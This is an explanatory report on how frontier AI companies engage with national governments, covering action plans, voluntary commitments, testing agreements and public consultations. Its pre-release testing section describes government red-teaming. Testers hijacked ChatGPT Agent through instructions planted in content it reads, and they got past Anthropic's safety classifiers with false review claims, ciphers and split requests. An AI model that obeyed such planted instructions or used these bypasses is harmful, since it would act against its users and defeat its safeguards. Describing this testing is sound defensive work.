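# How frontier AI developers should work with national governments on action plans, misuse risks and industry-wide frameworks

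## What companies and governments need from each other

A small number of companies train the most capable AI models, and since 2023 national governments have dealt with them directly. These dealings range from written comments on a draft policy to classified tests of unreleased models. Each side needs information the other holds. A government that wants to know what a new model can do has to ask the company that built it. The company often cannot tell whether its model would help somebody build a weapon, because much of the knowledge it would need is secret. Most disputes about the relationship concern what each side must disclose and who decides how to act on it.

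### Which companies count

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a company that stops advancing eventually ceases to be one. Legislators want a test they can apply in advance, so California's 2025 law, SB 53, uses the amount of computation instead. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. Heavier duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Legislators evidently knew that computation is only a proxy for capability, because they told a state department to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

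As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong on any list of frontier AI developers, and Meta and xAI belong on most. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that all five, along with the chip maker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pact of 29 September 2026. A December list of the signers in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) has SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify because they sell other companies' models as well as building their own.

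Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Z.ai are largely outside the arrangements Western governments have made. They publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so a foreign government can download and test the models without the developers' consent. The US testing centre has done so several times, according to the list of its work from NIST, the US standards agency.

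### What each side brings

Only the company can give examiners access to models still in training, finished models it is holding back, and copies without safeguards, meaning the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help. Examiners need the copies without safeguards most, because testing a safeguarded model mostly measures the safeguards, which a thief who stole the weights might well be able to remove. Developers frequently hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

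Companies also hold usage data, the record of what customers ask their models to do, where attempts at misuse often show up first. They employ many of the people who know how to get the best performance out of a new model. A tester without that skill can easily conclude that a model is harmless because they prompted it badly.

Companies need governments' knowledge of threats. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group called TRAINS, which brings together experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. More than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The Energy Department is relevant because it runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories. No AI company could assemble an equivalent group by hiring, because the knowledge belongs to the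 state and the law forbids the people who hold it from sharing it.

Governments also have power over the companies. They can compel disclosure, forbid a sale or fine a firm that misleads the public. They are large customers too, and the US centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluation at the point of purchase. An elected government also has a claim to speak for the public that no company has. A firm that decides by itself how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable makes that decision for many people who never authorised it to.

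Some governments also offer companies protection abroad. One official task of the US centre, NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The office that examines a company's model for dangerous capabilities must therefore also argue that company's case overseas, and it is not obvious that one office should do both.

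### A case: would the model help a novice make a pathogen?

Misuse risk is the chance that a person uses a model to do serious harm, for example in a cyberattack or in making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This risk is hard for companies and governments to judge together because of information asymmetry, which here means that the company knows much more than the government about the matter they are deciding. Neither better-educated officials nor better-intentioned companies would be enough to solve this problem, as the example of pathogens shows.

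An official who wants to know whether a new model would help someone with no laboratory training make a dangerous virus needs to measure uplift. This is how much better people do with the model than they would have done without it. Reading the model's answers is not enough, because a fluent answer may be wrong at a critical step or repeat what any textbook contains. The usual way to measure uplift is a human uplift study. The abstract of a RAND-led paper, which the testing contractor Signature Science (2026) reproduces, describes these as studies of AI's effect on human performance relative to a status quo, typically by randomised controlled trial.

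The researchers recruit novices and randomly divide them into two groups. One group uses the model, and the other uses an internet search engine and any other resources it would ordinarily have. Both attempt the same laboratory tasks, which are harmless stand-ins for the dangerous ones. In an invented example, 12 of 60 people succeed without the model and 27 of 60 succeed with it, so the success rate rises from 20% to 45%, an uplift of 25 percentage points. California's SB 53 uses a similar baseline, excluding from its definition of catastrophic risk any risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in substantially similar form.

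Governments and companies need each other to run such a study. The commercial version of the model will refuse the questions, so the company has to supply a version that answers them, and do so before release if the result is to affect the release. The company, in turn, needs the government's help to choose the stand-in tasks. A good choice depends on knowing which step in making a pathogen usually defeats real attackers, and much of that knowledge is in the records of old weapons programmes and in intelligence files. Without it, the company may measure uplift on a step that was never the obstacle, and it can't easily judge how serious an uplift of 25 points is.

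The methods for measuring uplift remain unsettled. On 24 November 2026 the US centre asked for public comment on a draft guide, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February as the closing date. Frontier developers are among the best placed to reply because they have run many uplift studies on their own models. The asymmetry therefore extends to the choice of methods, and access to a model does not remove it.

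### From loose to tight

The forms of engagement differ in how firmly they bind the company. One useful way to compare them is by what the company would lose if it withdrew.

| Form | What happens | What a company loses by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on policy | The company sends its views on a draft plan, rule or standard | Its say in the text |
| Voluntary commitments | The company makes a public promise to a government or the public that no law compels and no legal penalty backs directly | Reputation, and perhaps official goodwill |
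| Information sharing | The company passes on incidents, threats or test results | Whatever the others would have sent back |
| Pre-release testing | A government body examines a model before the company offers it to customers | Expert findings, and an outside check that customers may value |
| Co-regulation | Industry helps write detailed rules and the state gives them legal effect | It cannot leave without breaking the law |
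| Joint development | Company and government staff build a test, a safeguard or a system together | The shared work, and often a contract |

Voluntary commitments are the most visible form. Seven companies made the first set at the White House in July 2023, and their promises included technical ways to mark AI-made content, as The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023) reported. The Accord is another example, as is the Paris Call for AI Safety, whose signers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and France's Mistral, promised shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. Another set, the Dumfries House Principles, followed a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland; LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, counts ten principles.

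AI companies can share information with rivals as well as with governments. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) described the three companies pooling evidence of "adversarial distillation", in which an outsider collects a model's answers to train a copy. The companies have an obvious commercial motive to share this evidence, and they may not share news of their own safety failures as readily.

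SB 53 is a clear example of co-regulation. Each large frontier developer writes its own framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the statute requires the company to publish it and comply with it. Joint development is rarer, or at least less public. In the US, it can take the legal form of a cooperative research agreement, such as the one the US centre has signed with OpenMined, a non-profit organisation.

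The order of the last two forms is debatable because co-regulation places stronger legal obligations on a company, while joint development involves more sharing of staff and secrets than any statute does. A company that depends on government contracts, or fears a government's displeasure, may be unable in practice to refuse a request even when complying is legally voluntary.

### The main bodies, and a centre with three names

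CAISI, part of NIST at the US Commerce Department, tests models and is the industry's main point of contact in the federal government. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, so it has legal powers that the other two lack. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit where developers share safety practices and risk information. The forum's *Membership* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as its members.

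The American centre has changed its name, which makes older documents confusing. The Commerce Department set it up as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him as saying, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," though the centre was still meant to keep commercial systems secure.

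The second name change followed an order to all federal agencies. On 29 September 2026, the day of the Accord, President Trump ordered them to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, as Basu reported. By 12 October the press was using the centre's present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "SI" in the centre's recent publications therefore means what "AI" meant in the earlier ones, and is not a claim about how intelligent the systems are. The centre's work has changed less than its name, since it tested models for national security risks under all three names.

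### Chronology

- 21 July 2023: seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House (the date comes from a link in Longterm Wiki's copy of a later fact sheet).
- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum.
- 29 August 2024: Anthropic and OpenAI sign the first US access agreements, which NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced.
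- 28 March 2025: the Frontier Model Forum announces an information-sharing agreement.
- 3 June 2025: the US AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI.
- 29 September 2025: California enacts SB 53.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: a US order creates the category of "covered frontier model", one whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.
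- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the Accord.
- 4 October 2026: Trump announces a task force, the Super Intelligence Force.
- 10 November 2026: the press reports the company signatures on the Paris Call.
- 3 December 2026: the White House publishes deadlines under the Accord.
- 4 December 2026: the press reports the Dumfries House Principles.
- 31 December 2026: deadline for each Accord company to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls.
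- 31 January 2027: deadline for minimum internal standards, and target date for a compliance review by an independent board committee.

### Two opposite worries

One worry is that the companies will write their own rules, since officials who rely on a company to explain its technology may come to see the problem as the company does. This worry gets some support from a plan by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to launch a standards body without government oversight by early 2027, described in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight and that their model is FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers. But FINRA is overseen by a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the AI body would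 have no equivalent overseer.

The Frontier Model Forum's choice of directors is weaker evidence. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists six directors, four of whom have job titles in policy, public affairs or global affairs. People in these jobs would ordinarily represent a company to governments. This may only reflect whom companies send to industry boards, and we can infer little from it about the quality of the Forum's technical work.

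The other worry is that governments will pressure the companies to serve political ends. A state that can delay a release or cancel a contract can ask for things unrelated to safety, such as a model that treats the president more favorably, or help with surveillance. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in May that the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models. The leadership of the task force adds to the concern. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that Trump put it under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate the same companies for deceiving consumers. The task force's tone has also been more stern than cooperative. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted its message on reporting incidents: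 "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated."

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials at the testing centre would move to the White House and answer to two presidential advisers. The official explanation was poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which is plausible, and the report contained no claim that anyone had interfered with a test. Still, the move would leave fewer people between the evaluators and a president with strong views about particular companies.

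The obvious ways to reduce political influence over AI standards tend to increase company influence, and vice versa. Moving standards from politicians to an industry body leaves the companies in charge, while bringing the evaluators closer to the president gives the president more control. A testing centre with its own budget and a duty to report to the legislature might resist both kinds of pressure, but it would still depend on the companies for access to models and on the security agencies for classified information.

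## How companies take part in national action plans

An action plan is a government document that lists what the state, and sometimes named companies, will do about AI and by when. Most companies take part by sending written proposals while officials are drafting the plan, and later by supplying or staffing the resulting programmes. A few have also signed their own agreements with a government. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 illustrates the usual process well because the government eventually published the letters it received.

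### From request to plan

In January 2025 President Trump gave the job of writing the plan to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which in February asked for public comments by 15 March. On 21 March the law firm Mintz (2025) reported that 8,755 comments had arrived. The government had not yet published any, so outsiders could read only those that commenters had released themselves. NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation, later posted 10,068 comments.

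Anthropic (2025) sent OSTP ten pages of comments on 6 March. OpenAI (2025) sent fifteen pages on 13 March, and Google's twelve-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) has the same date. An agency writing a binding regulation must by law consider the comments it receives, but an action plan is not a regulation, so OSTP was free to ignore all three.

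Companies also talk to officials in person, and those talks rarely leave a public record. OpenAI ended its letter by saying it looked forward to discussing its proposals. When outsiders learn about such discussions, it is usually through leaks. For example, Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) recounts, based on unnamed people who were involved, that Anthropic's leaders described a new model to the White House in March 2026 as an "unstoppable weapon".

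The plan came out on 23 July 2025 with 103 recommendations. Most have a lead agency but no deadline, unlike the dated tasks that companies later accepted under the Accord. The White House issued three executive orders alongside the plan, and IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, notes that the orders bind federal agencies but the plan does not. The next day the White House published *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of praise from industry.

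### What three companies asked for

The table compares the companies' main requests with the text of the plan, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Fair use is the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying of copyrighted works. The H20 is a chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China. The "tiers" come from a January 2025 export rule that sorted countries by how freely they could buy advanced chips.

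| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | The plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | Relief from state rules on frontier models for companies that join a voluntary federal scheme | No request | Federal law that overrides state laws on frontier models | Agencies weigh a state's AI rules when awarding funds; no override |
| Copyright | Protect training on copyrighted works as fair use | No request | Keep fair use and exceptions for data mining | Nothing |
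| Model testing | A voluntary "front door" at the Commerce Department, with test facilities | Keep the US AI Safety Institute and build national security tests | Voluntary tests by the home government that other countries accept | CAISI tests frontier models in partnership with developers |
| Chip exports | More countries in the top tier, without caps on their computing power | Controls on the H20; a lower limit for orders that skip review | Lighter burdens on American cloud companies | Location checks on chips, controls on more chipmaking parts, export packages for allies |
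| Energy | Faster permits, AI economic zones, a national transmission act | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Reform of permits and transmission | Faster permits and federal land; no target in gigawatts |
| Government purchasing | Faster security approval | AI wherever federal staff process text, images, audio or video | Several vendors whose systems work together | A shared purchasing toolbox, and access for all staff whose work could benefit |

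The companies agreed on energy and purchasing, and the plan included much of what they wanted in those areas. No plan could have satisfied both Anthropic and OpenAI on chip exports, because Anthropic wanted tighter controls than the existing rule and OpenAI wanted looser ones for most countries.

### Why a match does not prove influence

The companies can't be credited with every match in the table, because others asked for the same things. The submission from IFP, a Washington think tank, had a section on building the state's capacity to evaluate American and foreign models. Just Security compared several submissions and found that Anthropic and another think tank, CNAS, both wanted agreements between governments to stop chip smuggling. Most of the submissions it covered called for a stronger export-control bureau.

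The companies also knew what the administration wanted. OpenAI opened with a quotation from Trump's executive order, and Google quoted Vice President Vance on the first page. OpenAI also backed investment measures that the administration had already proposed. A company that asks for what officials have already announced will usually see its request in the final text, but in such cases the government may have influenced the company rather than the reverse.

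OpenAI and Google both attached a notice that lets the government reuse their text in the plan "without attribution". The notices use the same wording, so this was presumably a standard condition of the request. An official could copy a company's sentence into national policy, and readers would have no way to tell that the company wrote it.

Companies also have an interest in claiming credit. On the day the plan was released, Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. Its first example was an instruction to the White House budget office to address "resource constraints, procurement limitations, and programmatic obstacles" to federal use of AI. Those words come from Anthropic's March letter. The plan gives the budget office a part in coordinating purchases, but it contains no such instruction. Anthropic also cited the plan's request for information about regulations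 that hinder AI, but its letter had asked for a narrower review of barriers to AI use inside federal agencies.

The companies' unsuccessful requests are more informative, because they show that a frontier developer could not simply dictate the plan's contents, at least on copyright and chip exports. OpenAI argued that without fair use "the race for AI is effectively over", and Google wanted similar protection, but the plan left copyright out. Anthropic asked for controls on the H20, and by July it was objecting to the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell the chip to China.

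State laws fit that conclusion less well. The plan stopped short of overriding them and acknowledged states' right to pass "prudent laws". The administration then moved towards the companies' position. Wilson Center describes an executive order in December 2025 that set up a process for identifying state laws to challenge, and a Justice Department task force in January 2026 to challenge them in court. In March the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose undue burdens, while leaving fair use to the courts, according to Jones Day's *White House Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026). OpenAI and Google therefore eventually got more of what they wanted than the July plan gave them. They may not have caused this shift, since an administration committed to deregulation had its own reasons for it.

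Comparing a published draft with the final text would give better evidence, but the US government asked for comments before it had a draft to show. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of three national consultations, was able to make that comparison for Colombia. The government there released its final AI roadmap six days after comments closed, and claimed that citizens had improved it even though the draft's structure and content were intact. Australia did better, because officials matched public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to design safety rules. Other studies, including *Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) and *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka), analyse the American letters themselves, but a list of requests cannot show which ones officials acted on.

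### What evidence do companies put in their comments?

Companies might influence a plan by supplying most of the facts behind it, even if nobody can trace a sentence in the plan to a company's letter. Legal scholars use the term "information capture" for a version of this, in which regulated firms gain control over decisions through the volume and technical complexity of what they submit. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in comments to US federal agencies.

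The researchers searched the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and kept 40 dockets from ten agencies. A docket is the public file for one proposed rule or request for information. Each docket had to be closely related to AI and have led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The dockets held 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then removed unreadable files, appendices and copies from letter-writing campaigns, which left 2,664 comments.

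To extract the citations, the team converted each comment to plain text and gave it to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Commenters cite sources by links, footnotes or reference lists, so the researchers wrote a separate prompt for each style. The model returned every citing sentence paired with its source. On 101 comments that the researchers had labelled by hand, it found about 90% of the citing sentences, and about 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. The team then used simple rules to sort the sources into research articles, legal sources, government resources and websites. Claude Opus 5 searched the web to classify the sources that the rules could not place. Claude was not confident about half of these, so the researchers coded that half by hand. Of the 623 confident answers they checked, 620 were right.

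Longer comments naturally cite more, so the statistical model compares comments of equal length. It also allows for the habits of particular organisations and for differences between dockets. A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The other groups compare as follows:

| Commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 times |
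| Civil society organisation | 2.32 times |
| Government body | 2.15 times |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 times |
| Individual | 0.62 times |

In public comments of the same length, universities cited nearly ten sources for every four that companies cited. The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the idea of information capture, and they note that this result fits badly with industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking".

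The researchers had also expected businesses to cite themselves more than others did, but found no reliable difference. Of the 779 commenters in this part of the study, 38 produced 55% of the self-citations. These 38 included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses and nine universities. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38.5% for universities. That comparison rests on only 117 business citations, and the researchers present it as a lead for further work.

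The counting is careful, but the number of citations is a crude measure of how much an official learns from a letter. Anthropic's submission on the Action Plan has seven footnotes, and five of them lead to the company's own publications or an essay by its chief executive. The submission's most important factual claim was that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at supporting parts of biological weapons development. The evidence came from Anthropic's internal tests, and voluntary exercises with the US and British institutes had supported it. A single citation of that kind can matter more than ten journal articles, but most officials cannot check it.

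The "business" category covers 709 comments from all kinds of firms, so its average is weak evidence about the few that train frontier models. Trade associations are counted separately, although they often speak for the same firms, and they cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate. Companies may be leaving the heavily documented arguments to their associations. The website category also mixes news stories with technical reports that companies publish on their own sites.

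Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used a citation or whether any regulator changed course because of one. Their study covers public letters, not private meetings. They acknowledge that industry has an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. If companies make their most important arguments in person, we should expect their letters to be thin, and the main finding is compatible with companies having a great deal of influence.

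### Carrying out the plan

Companies have more ways to take part after the US plan's publication than they did during its drafting. The plan called for OSTP to ask businesses which federal regulations were in their way, for the Commerce Department to collect export proposals from groups of companies, and for CAISI to test models together with their developers. Each gives companies another chance to influence what the government does, often with less public attention.

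The Wilson Center audited progress up to 27 August 2026. Agencies had completed seven of the 103 recommendations, partly implemented 54 and were working on nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public records. Agencies did better on recommendations that only required publishing a document than on those that depended on construction, money from Congress or agreement with companies and foreign governments. The export programme, for instance, had received 78 applications, but the department had not publicly named any package it had chosen. No public record showed how other agencies used CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models.

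Companies gain less than it seems from getting a recommendation into a national action plan, because agencies may not carry it out. This also weakens the complaint that companies dictate policy through consultations.

A major benefit of open comment is that it creates a public record of what companies ask for. Because OpenAI had released its letter, Fortune (2025) could compare the company's request for protection from state bills with Sam Altman's many earlier calls for regulation. Open comment also lets opponents respond to companies' requests. One batch of campaign letters in Tran and colleagues' collection came from artists and small studios attacking OpenAI and Google for their "recent demand" on copyright.

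Sceptics reply that officials may acknowledge comments without heeding them. Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which Tran and colleagues cite, found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research they review finds that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Both findings may well be true, and governments could address both by publishing a draft, logging meetings and explaining what changed. Companies could do some of this on their own by publishing all their submissions and listing the officials they met.

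### The British memoranda

Britain has gone beyond consultation by signing memoranda of understanding with Anthropic (February 2025), OpenAI (July 2025) and Google DeepMind (December 2025). Such memoranda record intentions but create no legal duties, and they do not commit the government to buying anything.

Anthropic agreed to explore how its models could improve public services and to work with UK AISI on security risks. OpenAI's memorandum is similar but also includes possible investment in British data centres. Google DeepMind offered British scientists priority access to some of its research models and promised an automated materials laboratory in 2026. The government mostly contributes access to departments with problems to solve and to UK AISI's researchers.

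The most visible product of the Anthropic agreement so far is an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website. In January 2026 the government announced that Anthropic would help build and pilot it, starting with support for people looking for work. Much of the rest of the agreement is hard to assess, because almost any activity would fulfil a promise to "explore" something. It is easier to check whether DeepMind's laboratory has opened.

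Supporters can fairly say that a memorandum is quick and lets a government use a new model while it is still new. It also gives UK AISI an ongoing relationship with companies that British law does not require to cooperate. The objection is that the government picked its partners without an open competition, and those partners want to sell to it. Ordinary purchasing rules still apply to any contract, but a company that has spent a year designing a pilot inside a department will know better than its rivals what the eventual tender requires. Publishing the results of each pilot, including the failures, would reduce this advantage.

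### Research partnerships in the United States

American agencies have tended to build partnerships around scientific research. The National AI Research Resource gives academics access to computing power and models. By the Wilson Center's count, 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors have supplied it, and it has supported more than 600 research teams. Companies also work with the Energy Department's national laboratories. In its March letter, OpenAI mentions a joint event where 1,500 scientists tried its tools.

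Trump launched a larger effort, the Genesis Mission, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order directed the Energy Department to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single research platform, and to demonstrate a first working capability on at least one scientific problem within 270 days. It also called for standard terms on who owns the resulting inventions and how to protect trade secrets. In December the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

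Partnerships between the laboratories and AI companies are attractive because they combine experimental data and equipment that no AI company owns with models that no laboratory could train. Much of the output is science, which is easier to judge than a policy promise. But the public may pay for the data while the companies keep the gains. Good ownership terms would resolve most of this concern, so the contracts deserve at least as much attention as the announcements.

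Dependence on one company is harder to fix. A laboratory that builds its methods around one company's model may find it hard to switch to another, and the department's experts also advise the government on whether such models are dangerous. Using several suppliers helps, as does separating the scientists who test models from those who rely on them.

### A joint project to build frontier AI

Governments and companies would cooperate most closely by building models together. OpenAI proposed a limited version in its letter, asking the government to fund custom models trained on classified data for national security work that has no commercial market. Belfield (2024) went much further in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposing that the United States, its allies and the companies carry out frontier training runs as one project.

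The partners would first agree on a pilot, run it, and gradually increase investment if it worked. They would later merge the remaining frontier projects into the joint one, and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Training would take place at facilities with extensive security controls. Companies would have a strong reason to join because members would get access to the advanced chips they need. Belfield argues that such a project could be more legitimate, more secure and less prone to misuse than one run by a technology company or a single state.

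Security is probably the strongest part of this case. A company on its own will struggle to protect its models from a determined foreign intelligence service, and a state partner could help. Developers inside one project would also have less reason to cut their safety tests short to beat each other.

Belfield concedes that building institutions like this may take years or decades, and that the scheme would be much less useful if progress stopped depending on very large amounts of computing power. Belfield expected that a training run in 2030 might need five gigawatts of electricity and cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. Six months later, Anthropic projected the same five gigawatts for 2027. But OpenAI was telling the White House that hundreds of billions of dollars in private funds were available for AI infrastructure, so companies may not need a state partner to fund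 it.

The most serious drawback is the concentration of power. Once the remaining projects have joined, one organisation would control the most capable models, and customers, critics and dissenting engineers would have nowhere else to go. The government would also own a share of the organisation it is supposed to regulate. Involving allies is meant to limit this danger, since several governments could check one another. But the United States would lead the project, and in June 2026 its administration temporarily restricted foreigners' access to an Anthropic model, as the Wilson Center recounts. An ally would want firm guarantees against similar restrictions before it paid for a data centre in the United States.

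Allies could ask for data centres on their own territory and a veto over military uses. These terms would spread control more widely, but would also slow decisions and create more sites to defend. A pilot would test the security and cost-sharing fairly well, but would show much less about how the partners would behave once they had no competitors, and by then the merger would be hard to undo.

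## Government testing of models before release

Pre-release testing is the closest regular contact between a frontier developer and a state, short of building models together. The United States has two channels for it. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has signed agreements with individual companies since 2024. An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a White House framework for models with strong cyber capabilities, and the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models it covers. Participation in both is formally voluntary.

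### How an access agreement works

A company and the testing body usually sign a memorandum of understanding. NIST announced that under the first two American memoranda, which Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, the US centre would receive major new models before and after their public release. Access after release matters because companies keep changing a model once it is on sale, and some attacks become possible only when the model is part of a finished product.

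Testers usually want the commercial version of a model as well as a copy with reduced or removed safeguards. They use the commercial version to measure how much skill and time an attacker needs to get round the safeguards. Abilities that would be too dangerous if the safeguards failed in an afternoon may be tolerable if the safeguards take experts weeks to defeat.

The centre's own staff run tests, and specialists from other agencies can join them. The agreements of May 2026 also support testing in classified environments, according to NIST. A question drawn from an intelligence file is itself secret, so a tester can't safely send it to a company's ordinary servers. Running the model on a classified government network avoids this problem, but a copy of the weights may then sit on computers the company does not control.

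The company gets findings and suggested improvements, and decides what to do about them. NIST calls the resulting changes voluntary, and neither of its announcements mentions any power to block or delay a release or to order a change.

### The American agreements since 2024

The centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had renegotiated its two older agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called those partnerships "ongoing".

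In 2024, NIST described the purpose of the work as safety research and promised the companies feedback, in close collaboration with the British institute. In 2026, it emphasised national security and understanding "the state of international AI competition", and did not mention Britain. The tests may not have changed much, but a company that signed up to learn about its model's faults is now also helping the government track who is ahead. The government can use that information in trade policy, for purposes that have little to do with safety.

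The centre's count of more than 40 evaluations seems to include assessments made after release, which the agreements also cover, so the number of pre-release tests is probably lower. If the count began with the first agreements, the centre has completed about two evaluations a month. That is a respectable pace on $10 million a year, the funding reported in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

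The centre may struggle to keep that up. One director left within days of being appointed in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. In November the head of NIST was still filling in as director. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one of the companies it tests finds the tests useful.

Contractors can supply some of the missing capacity. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test it made with the centre that is meant to help agencies judge how risky a model is in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). However, Scale is not neutral, because Meta bought nearly half of it in 2025.

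### What the testers have found

The most specific public results date from September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that government testers had found in their products.

OpenAI's main example was ChatGPT Agent, which operates a web browser and other software on a user's behalf. The US centre had early access, which helped its staff understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two conventional security flaws that at first looked useless because of other defences. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack, which worked about half the time, could take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

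Anthropic let the American and British institutes attack its classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. The testers got past early versions by adding false claims, such as that a human had already reviewed the material. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers or broke them into harmless-looking pieces. One technique worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

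These are good results, since outsiders found serious flaws that the companies' own staff had missed. But both accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose and had an incentive to present the partnership as productive. Neither includes a count of the findings the company rejected or left unfixed. Outsiders found the ChatGPT Agent flaws after the launch, so that case is stronger evidence for continuing access than for testing before release.

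A test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the US government, UK AISI and other organisations spent thousands of hours attacking them. According to Anthropic, none found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request (Quartz, 2026). Within days of the launch, the US administration put both models under export controls. This effectively took them off the market until Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen their security, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Either the testers had not looked for what worried the officials, or the test results had not reassured the officials.

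### Britain's institute

UK AISI does similar work with about eight times CAISI's budget, according to a comparison in ABC News, or roughly $80 million a year. It has hired more than a hundred technical staff, enough to keep specialist teams on biology, cyberattacks and safeguards at the same time.

The UK institute's access still depends on developers' continuing consent. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, drew on a Financial Times report to write that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to let the institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic had signed a memorandum with Britain the year before, and the institute had tested Mythos 5 three months earlier. Officials were reportedly concerned, but the memorandum contained nothing they could enforce.

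The British institute publishes more than the American one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pooled results from more than 30 models. The testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, although finding them took many times longer on some newer models. Pooling makes it easier for companies to cooperate, since readers mostly can't tell which model did badly. For the same reason, the report does little to help a hospital or a bank choose between two products.

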